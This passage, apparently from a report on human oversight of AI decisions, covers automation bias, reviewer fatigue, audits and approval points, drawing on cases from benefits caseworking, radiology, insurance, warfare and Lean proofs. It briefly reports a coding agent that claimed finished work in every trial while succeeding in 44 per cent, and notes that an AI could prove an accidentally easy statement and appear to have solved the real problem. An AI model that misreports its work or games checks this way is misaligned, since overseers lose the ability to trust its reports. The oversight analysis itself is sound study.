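Feedback matters too, because people can't learn when to trust a model if they never find out when it was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten told any participants the right answer after each case. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases with no practice, so participants had little chance to learn the AI's weaknesses.

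Berger and colleagues found that feedback seemed particularly useful when combined with explanations of the AI's output. With explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combinations fell 0.31 short of the better partner. With both, they came out about 0.3 ahead, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. A plausible reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people learn from feedback which explanations to believe. No study in the group randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result.

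Research on predicting crime offers some further support. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that ordinary people predicted reoffending fairly well in one experiment where they learned immediately whether each prediction was right, and considerably worse in experiments where they didn't. Most officials don't get such immediate feedback. If the benefits agency wrongly refuses the cleaner and she doesn't appeal, the caseworker who approved the refusal may never hear about the mistake. Even if the agency tells caseworkers about every successful appeal, they will learn much more about wrong refusals than about wrong payments.

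Incentives may explain why paid online workers were so ready to accept the AI's answers. They earn more by finishing quickly, and nobody suffers if they are wrong. A caseworker with a target of 200 files a day has a similar reason to hurry, but the caseworker's mistakes harm real claimants. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that making users feel accountable for their own decisions could reduce automation bias. But accountability can also distort decisions. If managers discipline caseworkers only for mistakes they make after overruling the model, the safest course for caseworkers is to accept every recommendation.

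Requiring people to monitor a system does not ensure that they correct its mistakes. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, the opposite of what happened in Allegheny County. Such monitors could pass a check on how often they intervene and still leave the worst errors in place.

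Ziadeh and Knoche report that people depend more on AI when a case has more variables or the evidence is mixed. They also found that most of the studies showing automation bias asked participants to predict the future. Reviewers can more easily check whether a payroll entry says "back wages" than whether a defendant will return to court. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also notes that users defer more as an output becomes harder to check. It cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

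AI has helped doctors more in screening than in open-ended diagnosis, and Sánchez suggests this is because screening results take less effort to check. A doctor can look at a spot that software marks on an image, but checking a diagnosis proposed by a language model may take nearly as much thought as making one. No trial in the review tested this hypothesis directly. If it is right, a review step is least reliable in the cases where people most want help.

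### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of mistakes over the years if they get less practice at working unaided. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In one randomised trial with 685 patients, software that marks suspicious growths on the screen raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

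In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors performed unaided after four Polish centres had introduced such software. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4 per cent) in the three months before the introduction, and in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies (22.4 per cent) in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had measured.

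The main criticism is that the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software. Patients in the second period may have been healthier, or the detection rate may have varied with the season. The doctors may also have changed how they worked for reasons other than lost skill. Sánchez therefore treats the result as an early signal, and found no other direct evidence of skill loss that met the review's criteria. The study also covered only three months in one country, so it can't show whether the decline lasts or whether practice would reverse it.

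In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) propose a better test, which would compare people who lose an algorithm after using it for some time with people who never had it. Their trial would randomly assign some people to work with the algorithm throughout, some to work without it, and the rest to start or stop using it at different times. This would separate the effect of long use from seasonal changes and other trends that affect everyone. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with repeated use, so most could not have detected a loss of skill.

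For a patient whose doctor always has the software, some loss of unaided skill may be acceptable if more adenomas are found. It is a greater problem when the person's job is to catch the software's mistakes. Suppose long use of the benefits model reduced caseworkers' catch rate from 60 to 47 per cent, a drop of about a fifth, which is roughly the relative fall in the Polish study. With the false override rate still at 2 per cent, the month's errors would rise from 780 to about 910. If the catch rate fell below 38 per cent, the caseworkers would introduce more errors than they corrected.

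Nobody knows whether caseworkers would lose skill at a similar rate, since reading a payroll record is very different from searching for growths on a screen. The agency could find out by giving caseworkers a random 200 claims a month without the model's recommendation and tracking their accuracy. At 15 minutes a claim, this would take 50 hours of staff time a month, plus the time needed to establish the right answers. It would also keep the caseworkers in practice.

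## How much AI output can people check?

At 15 minutes a claim, the benefits agency would need 5,000 hours to review a month's 20,000 claims. A full-time caseworker has perhaps 130 hours a month for reading files, after leave, meetings and training, so the agency would need about 38 reviewers. Shorter reviews take far fewer people:

| Time per claim | Hours a month | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
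| 15 minutes | 5,000 | 38 |
| 5 minutes | 1,667 | 13 |
| 2 minutes | 667 | 5 |
| 20 seconds | 111 | 1 |

In practice, the budget usually sets the number of caseworkers, and that number determines how long each can spend on a file. Ten caseworkers have 1,300 hours in total, or just under four minutes a claim. If a recession doubles the number of claims and the agency hires nobody, they have less than two minutes a claim, even though the rule still requires a caseworker to review every one. If a legislature wanted someone to read the cleaner's payroll record properly, paying for 28 extra caseworkers would achieve more than adding the word "meaningful" to the rule.

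The agency could instead have its ten reviewers spend 15 minutes on each of the 5,000 refusals, but then nobody would check the payments. Or it could let claims wait. If 20,000 claims arrive each month and caseworkers can finish only 19,000, the backlog will reach 6,000 after six months, and a new claimant will wait more than nine days before anyone opens the file.

As a model becomes more accurate, reviewers spend longer finding each error. If the model gets 5 per cent of claims wrong and caseworkers catch 60 per cent of the errors, they find 600 errors in 5,000 hours of review, at about eight hours each. If the model's error rate falls to 1 per cent, they find only 120 in the same time, at about 42 hours each. Managers will then be tempted to cut the review, and they may be right to, since reviewers of a very accurate model can easily introduce more errors than they correct.

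### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

Many US states required a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refused it on medical grounds. At the American insurer Cigna, software much simpler than current AI compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepted for it, and doctors then signed the refusals in batches. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and that one doctor had refused 121,000 of them.

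At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At 15 minutes each, they would take 75,000 hours, or two months' work for nearly 290 doctors.

Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal in the usual way could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars, so the company had found it cheaper to pay many small bills. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A proper review of each claim would probably have cost more than that, so the refusals would save money only if nobody opened the files.

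Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had designed the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that reviews took place after treatment, so no patient went without care. After Congress and regulators began asking questions, Cigna told ProPublica it welcomed the chance to explain the process.

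Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only about 5 per cent to do so. One patient, a doctor, appealed Cigna's refusal to cover a $350 bill for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

A licensed doctor had signed every one of these refusals, as California's SB 1120 now requires. The law also requires the doctor to consider the patient's history, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. But it lets the insurer decide how many doctors to employ.

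### When more review catches less

If the agency has five reviewers, each of them gets about 200 files a day. The arithmetic so far assumes that the last file gets as much attention as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what could happen if it doesn't, for a person who approves the actions of AI agents. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score, allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest to the person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, is:

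r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their attention starts to decline. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. The chance of catching one falls to 60 per cent by the 45th review and stays at 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions, such as installing a software package or deleting files, and varied the threshold. An action counted as dangerous if the agent should have asked for approval or should not have taken it at all.

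| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, reviewing every action is less safe than reviewing about two-thirds of them. Each harmless action the guard escalates uses up attention the reviewer may need for a dangerous one later in the queue. Escalating too few actions is also unsafe, because the guard then lets dangerous ones through without review.

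These figures come from a simulation, not from data on people. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows directly from it. If the capacity were 125 or more, the reviewer would never tire and reviewing everything would be safest. The formula also doesn't account for breaks, and it assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. The percentages are high partly because Turan deliberately chose hard cases, which the guard scored poorly. The labels are also debatable. When Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, one called 87 of the actions safe and another only 45.

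The idea comes from research on "learning to defer", which studies when an algorithm should decide a case and when it should pass it to a human expert. Most of this research assumes that the expert's accuracy never changes. Turan cites two exceptions. FALCON models the expert's fatigue with a curve based on psychology. DeCCaF keeps each expert's error rate fixed but limits how many cases each can take and weighs some mistakes more heavily than others.

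More review can also add errors at the benefits agency, because caseworkers sometimes change correct recommendations. Turan's figures leave out these false overrides. Suppose the model gets 10 of a caseworker's 200 daily claims wrong. The caseworker catches 60 per cent of the errors in the first 50 files and 20 per cent after that, and wrongly changes 2 per cent of correct recommendations throughout. Reading all 200 in random order would remove three errors and add about four, leaving slightly more than the original 10. If the caseworker read a random 50 and approved the rest unread, about 9.5 errors would remain. If the agency could pick out 50 claims that contained six of the ten errors, and the caseworker read only those, about seven would remain.

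That last improvement depends on the agency knowing which claims are suspicious. It can spot the cleaner's claim because the records conflict. But if the model misreads a record and nothing else in the file contradicts the mistake, the error will probably be among the 150 that nobody reads.

### Code that waits for a reader

Programmers usually read one another's changes before adding them to the main program. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that large organisations were short of reviewers even before AI agents began writing changes. Suppose a team of ten produces 20 changes a day and each takes half an hour to review. Reviewing takes 10 of the team's 80 daily working hours. If agents raise the total to 160 changes, reviewing them all would take all 80 hours. If the team has time to review only 60, the queue grows by 100 a day and reaches 500 by the end of a five-day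 week. The team must then slow the agents down or approve changes it hasn't read.

The second option is risky, because agents submit bad work as readily as good work. Jarmak describes an evaluation in which one model submitted a finished change in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44 per cent of them.

Automatic tests cost little to run and can reject many failures before a person looks at them. But a change can pass its tests because they don't cover the part that matters, so a team that relies on tests still has to spend time deciding what to test. Jarmak also points out that a reviewer who sees only a compact list of changed lines may miss the agent's riskiest decisions.

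### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled software for command and intelligence. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month.

On the first day, that was one target every 86 seconds. Each target may have had more than 86 seconds of review, since many teams can work at once and planners may have chosen some targets well in advance. But giving every target two hours of an analyst's time that day would have taken 250 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review the intelligence, and that "mistakes will be made".

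One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children, while a UN mission counted 157. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026), an Associated Press report, attributes the deaths to an American missile. The US military had not officially accepted responsibility by September, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026). In July members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

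The causes are less certain, because the public knows of them only through leaks. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that the internal inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images and excessive trust in AI. Bloomberg also listed staffing cuts as a cause, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article whose headline goes further than the leak.

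AI's role in the strike is still disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both could be true. US policy requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force but does not specify how much. An officer who approved the target from the same outdated images would have had little chance of noticing the mistake.

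US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and begun using AI more widely to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World reports. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. An AI system that copies the existing process can make the same mistake faster. The added check could help if it draws on newer images or separate records, but if it draws on the same database, it will probably repeat the error.

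### Seventeen million lines

Some AI output is too long for any realistic number of reviewers to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof, which Alpöge produced with Anthropic's AI model Claude, is 17 million lines long. A person who spent ten seconds on each line, for 130 hours a month, would need about 30 years to read it.

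People could trust the proof within a day because it is written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how dozens of volunteers compiled the code and got the same result. They then ran several checking programs, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. The volunteers ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere. One checker took 28 minutes and another just over three (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

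People had to check that Claude had proved the right statement, but they didn't have to trust it or follow its reasoning. A checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. In Lean, the hypothesis is that, excluding the negative even numbers and the point 1, every point where a function called zeta equals zero has a real part of one half. Experts had already vetted this wording for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines that a person has to read to trust a later, shorter edition of the proof that also includes several related results.

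Even a short statement can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the version is false and nobody could prove it. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because an AI could prove it and appear to have solved the real problem.

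The first formal version of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean needed a correction. It did not exclude the point 1, where zeta is undefined in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign it a value. Two mathematicians noticed the gap. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) explains that if the assigned value had been zero, the formal statement would have been "trivially false". The value isn't zero, so the gap was harmless, but noticing it required an understanding of the hypothesis.

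The label "checked in Lean" can therefore suggest that more was checked than actually was. Xena found 290 results with Lean code among the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader might assume so. Other statements are too long to read quickly. A computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the "sporadic" groups.

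Few other outputs can have a checker like this, because the checker needs an exact definition of a correct output. The agency could write a program to check that the model had added up the cleaner's income correctly and applied the $1,000 limit. The program could also exclude back wages if the payroll record labelled them. But it couldn't prove that a stay in hospital is a good cause for lateness, because the agency's rules leave that to judgement.

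A checker also can't tell whether the information it receives is true. Mathematicians don't have this problem, since a proof contains everything needed to check it. But the cleaner's employer may have typed the wrong figure into the payroll record, and a program that looks only at the record can't detect the error. Similarly, a military program could confirm that a missile's coordinates match the target list without detecting that the list is years out of date.

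### What a random audit can find

An organisation that can't check every output can still read a random sample of them properly. To estimate an error rate of about p to within a margin of d, it needs a sample of roughly:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

If about 5 per cent of the agency's decisions are wrong and it wants to know the rate to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives a sample of about 1,825 claims. The number falls to about 1,670 because the agency has only 20,000 claims to draw from. Reading those for 15 minutes each takes about 420 hours, which is work for a little over three reviewers instead of 38.

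The required sample hardly grows with the volume of output. If the agency had two million claims a month, it would need to read about 1,820 of them for the same precision, whereas full review would take more than 3,800 caseworkers. Audits are therefore most attractive for systems that produce too much for people to read in full.

Random samples are much weaker at finding rare errors. If staff read 400 random claims and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.75 per cent, which is 150 wrong decisions a month. A fault that affects only 20 claims a month has about a one in three chance of appearing in the sample. If it persists for six months, monthly audits of the same size have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one case, but by then the fault will have affected 120 people.

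The estimate also depends on how many errors the auditors catch. Suppose they find 20 errors among 400 claims but overlook four in every ten. The sample then contains about 33 errors, and the month's total is about 1,700 rather than 1,000. Auditors who miss the same errors about back wages as the caseworkers would report even fewer, so they need to read the files more carefully than the caseworkers do. The agency might have two experienced officials read each file separately and call the employer when they disagree.

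Lewis argues that armed forces need to check results too, because a military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. An audit of results could have shown how often Maven's target list was out of date, but it would have come too late for the people already killed in the strikes it reviewed.

Auditing the reviewers requires a different sample, because most outputs are correct and reveal little about whether a reviewer catches errors. Jarmak illustrates this for automated graders with 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A representative sample of 100 contains two defects, so a single miss changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. Auditors can instead oversample suspect cases and then weight the results to match the whole. If 500 of the month's claims involve back wages, a random sample of 400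 will contain about ten of them. Drawing 200 from that group alone would give the agency a much better estimate of how often it wrongly refuses people like the cleaner, but someone must first suspect that back-wage claims are prone to error.

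## Where should an approval point go, and what makes it work?

The benefits agency can use a random audit to learn how often it wrongly refuses people, but not to stop a particular refusal letter. An approval point can stop the letter if the review comes early enough and the caseworker can notice the mistake.

### Before the harm becomes permanent

An approval point should come before the first step that nobody can undo. Jarmak gives the example of a software change that becomes irreversible when a team deploys it. A review after deployment can then only record what happened. The EDPS raises a similar problem with systems that pick out people for arrest and search. An officer who checks the system's choice afterwards can release an innocent suspect but can't undo the arrest.

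In the cleaner's case, the approval point belongs before the refusal letter goes out, because sending it can be irreversible. This is easy to miss, since the agency can overturn a refusal on appeal and pay her the missing money. But if she loses her flat in the meantime, the agency can't give it back.

Where an approval point should go also depends on the size of the possible harm, because review costs money. Suppose a 15-minute review costs the agency $10 in wages. In the earlier example, reviewing all 20,000 claims cut wrong decisions from 1,000 to 780. The agency would therefore spend $1,000 per 100 claims to prevent 1.1 mistakes, which is worthwhile only if a mistake does more than about $900 of harm. A $40 overpayment does far less harm than that, while a false accusation of fraud can easily do more. A wrong refusal may do more or less, depending on how close the claimant is to missing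 the rent.

Jarmak advises keeping a separate record for each kind of action. Hundreds of successful service restarts are not evidence that the same system can safely replace passwords. Jarmak also recommends permanently requiring human authorisation for irreversible actions with wide effects, whatever the system's record. This advice is sensible, but it rests more on engineering judgement than on experiments.

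### Approving the plan, each step or the result

The agency can also choose whether its staff approve the plan (the instructions for processing claims), each step the model takes, or only its final recommendation. Programmers face a similar choice with AI coding tools, which may prompt them to approve a plan or individual commands. In this example, the model works in three steps: it extracts the claimant's income, applies the rules on income and lateness, and drafts a letter.

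| Error | Approving the plan | Approving each step | Approving the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions wrongly count back wages | Can stop it for every claim at once | Can stop it one claim at a time | Can stop it if the caseworker reopens the payroll record |
| The instructions are right, but the model misreads one payroll record | Cannot stop it | Can stop it before later steps rely on it | Can stop it if the caseworker reopens the payroll record |
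| A claimant had a good reason for filing late | Can send all late claims to a person, but cannot judge the reason | Can stop it if the caseworker sees the hospital letter | Can stop it if the caseworker sees the hospital letter |
| The letter states the wrong amount | Cannot stop it | Can stop it at the last step | Can stop it only if the caseworker sees the letter itself |

Spending one afternoon carefully reviewing the plan before approving it could prevent the back-wage error in all 500 claims it might affect this month. But approval doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the plan.

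Approving each step would require 60,000 approvals a month. At two minutes each, these would take 2,000 hours, while spending two minutes on each final result would take 667. A step can also look correct by itself. The cleaner's payroll record does add up to $1,400, so a caseworker who checks only the addition will approve it.

A caseworker who approves the final result can consider everything together, but has to work backwards from "refuse" to find the line about back wages. The agency would probably do best to approve the instructions whenever they change and have caseworkers approve refusals before the letters go out. It could also check the extracted income where the records conflict.

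An approval should cover only the version the caseworker saw. If the caseworker approves a letter on Monday and the employer sends a corrected payroll record on Tuesday, the system should not use Monday's approval to send a letter on Wednesday. Jarmak recommends that systems reject stale approvals and request new ones when the proposed action changes.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

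Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this effectively only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can change the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including what they could do about a problem.
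- **Self-control:** they can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to do the job properly.

The EDPS adopts these conditions and recommends regular external audits of human oversight. Its suggested audits cover how heavily reviewers rely on the system, when they see its output, whether the screen helps them, and whether training and workplace culture encourage them to challenge it. Jarmak also turns the four conditions into questions about a working approval point. At the benefits agency, an auditor could check the following:

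| Condition | What to check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Reject a test claim and follow it through the system | The original refusal letter goes out anyway |
| Epistemic access | Ask a caseworker to find the evidence behind a recommendation | The screen shows only the model's summary |
| Self-control | Examine daily targets, breaks and the default settings on the screen | Caseworkers have two minutes a file, or "approve" is already selected |
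| Fitting intentions | Compare staff targets with the purpose of the review, and ask what happens after an override | Managers reward only speed or savings |

The first check is important because staff may not be free to use a power that the rules give them, and an auditor who reads only the rules would miss this. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

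Software can also remove the power. Jarmak built an approval queue to hold certain actions by an AI agent until a person decided. An audit found that some scripts kept running when a required component was missing, so actions could go ahead without approval. The benefits agency should therefore use a copy of its system that can't send real letters to test what happens when part of the system fails.

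Giving reviewers more to read does not necessarily inform them better. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients, and chose less accurately when the system gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. An explanation is most useful when it lets the reviewer check something that was hidden or too difficult to check. The caseworker needs a link to the relevant line of the cleaner's payroll record more than a fluent paragraph about why her income is too high.

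An overseer's self-control depends heavily on the job. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight is ineffective if the work is so dull that a normal person can't help losing concentration. Telling the person to pay attention does little to help. Jarmak cites a study of pathologists in which time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe, though no more frequent.

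An organisation can also undermine good intentions even if nobody in it is malicious. The EDPS reports a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating work may encourage better intentions, although designers can't prevent every conflict of interest.

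Sterz and colleagues point out that paperwork can have a similar effect. If caseworkers must write a report only when they override the model, agreeing is easier. The agency could instead ask for one sentence of evidence with every refusal, whether or not the caseworker agrees with the model.

The conditions can also affect one another. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about the situation and less connected to the resulting crash. Similarly, a caseworker who can't change a refusal may see little reason to understand it.

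An auditor can use the four conditions to identify why a review is likely to fail, but the conditions do not include a threshold for passing. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient" because this varies with the setting. Their framework is a conceptual argument that, as Jarmak notes, they did not validate empirically. Caseworkers might satisfy the auditor on all four conditions and still miss half of the model's errors.

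### Who should judge first?

Most review screens show the AI's answer before the person has formed their own. This saves time, but the answer can become an anchor that pulls the person's judgement towards it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score and then pays more attention to facts that fit it. A caseworker who sees "refuse: income over limit" may likewise stop reading when they reach the $1,400 figure.

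The agency could have caseworkers record their own decision before they see the model's. Jarmak describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which 199 participants used AI advice under several arrangements that forced them to think for themselves. These arrangements reduced overreliance on the AI, while explanations did not. But participants most disliked the arrangements that worked best, and the benefits went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

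Judging first also takes time. If caseworkers must spend 15 minutes reading each claim in full before they see the recommendation, the model saves almost no labour and serves only as a second opinion. Some caseworkers may also defend their first answer after seeing a correct recommendation that contradicts it. But the agency learns how accurate its caseworkers are without the model, and they stay in practice. Judging first suits rare, serious decisions such as fraud findings.

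Two people could also judge each case separately. Germany's breast-screening programme uses two independent radiologists, with a consensus conference or arbitration if needed, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. At the benefits agency, the result would depend on how the two caseworkers settled their disagreements.

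If two caseworkers each catch 60 per cent of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 84 per cent. But if either can overturn the model alone, they will also overturn about 750 correct recommendations a month, leaving about 910 wrong decisions, compared with 780 after review by one caseworker. If a senior official instead settles their disagreements and is right nine times out of ten, only about 290 wrong decisions will remain. This requires a second reading of all 20,000 claims and a third reading of about 1,200.

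These gains largely disappear if both caseworkers see the same misleading summary. For example, if the summary hides half of the errors, and each caseworker catches 20 per cent of the hidden errors and all of the others, each still catches 60 per cent overall. Together they catch only 36 per cent of the hidden errors, so their combined rate is 68 per cent instead of 84. The second caseworker adds little because the summary draws both people's attention away from the same lines. Showing the second caseworker the first one's decision creates a similar problem.

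### One reader or two: the Swedish trial

A Swedish trial tested a different approach, in which an AI score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, and the radiologists saw the score before reading the image. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

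In the AI-supported arm of the trial reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2 per cent of mammograms. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to reveal the marks only after reading the image themselves.

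The final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Together, the two papers report:

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
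| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The number of readings fell by 44 per cent, mainly because most mammograms needed one radiologist instead of two. The trial supports being selective about the second review, but it doesn't show that an organisation can safely skip the first, because the software did not clear anyone by itself.

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Their rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the result does not establish that AI reduced them. Even the top of that range was below the 20 per cent increase that the researchers had decided in advance to accept, which is good evidence that halving most of the reading did not make screening much worse.

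Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent with AI. The increase was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared later, so finding them early could help. Others might never have caused harm, and detecting those is called overdiagnosis. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. However, Hernström and colleagues report that the extra cancers were mostly small and invasive, with no increase in the lowest-grade early form.

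The trial's double readings were not independent. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the second radiologist could see both the first one's assessment and the AI score. The researchers wanted the score to make radiologists more alert when the risk was high and less inclined to raise false alarms when it was low. The radiologists did not simply follow the software, however. It flagged about 1 per cent of mammograms as extra-high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of them.

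Other researchers have kept the AI separate from the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results, and the software could send a mammogram to a consensus conference even if neither had flagged it. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies with other arrangements in which AI raised cancer detection by 4 to 5 per cent, compared with 29 per cent in their own trial. That comparison favours showing radiologists the score, but the studies also used different software. Their trial also changed the number of readers and introduced the AI's score and marks at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

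Breast screening also has advantages that the benefits agency lacks. The researchers could use tissue samples and a cancer registry to find out who had cancer. Their 16 radiologists were mostly very experienced, and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone. The standard group provided a measured baseline. After 80,000 women had enrolled, the researchers checked that the AI group's detection rate was above a safety limit of 3 cancers per 1,000 women.

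There is no registry of wrongly refused benefits, and the cleaner may never appeal. The agency could create a baseline by randomly assigning claims to its present process or to a selective one, then having experienced officials determine the correct decisions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 5 to 4 per cent, it would need to check about 6,700 claims in each group. At 15 minutes a claim, checking both groups would take about 3,400 hours. That is a lot of work, but less than the 5,000 hours needed to review one month's claims in full.

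The agency would have to repeat some of this work whenever the model changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography system. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of cancers found at screening, and the older to 87.1 per cent. A rule that sends only top scores to a second reader would therefore work differently after an update. New data can have a similar effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers had to recalibrate the threshold of Google's mammography system when they ran it at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service.

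### Testing the approval step

Even without a trial, the agency can measure what share of errors its caseworkers catch by planting known ones. Security screening already does this through Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes. Fictional threats are inserted into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, and screeners learn immediately whether they noticed them, so the test also gives them practice.

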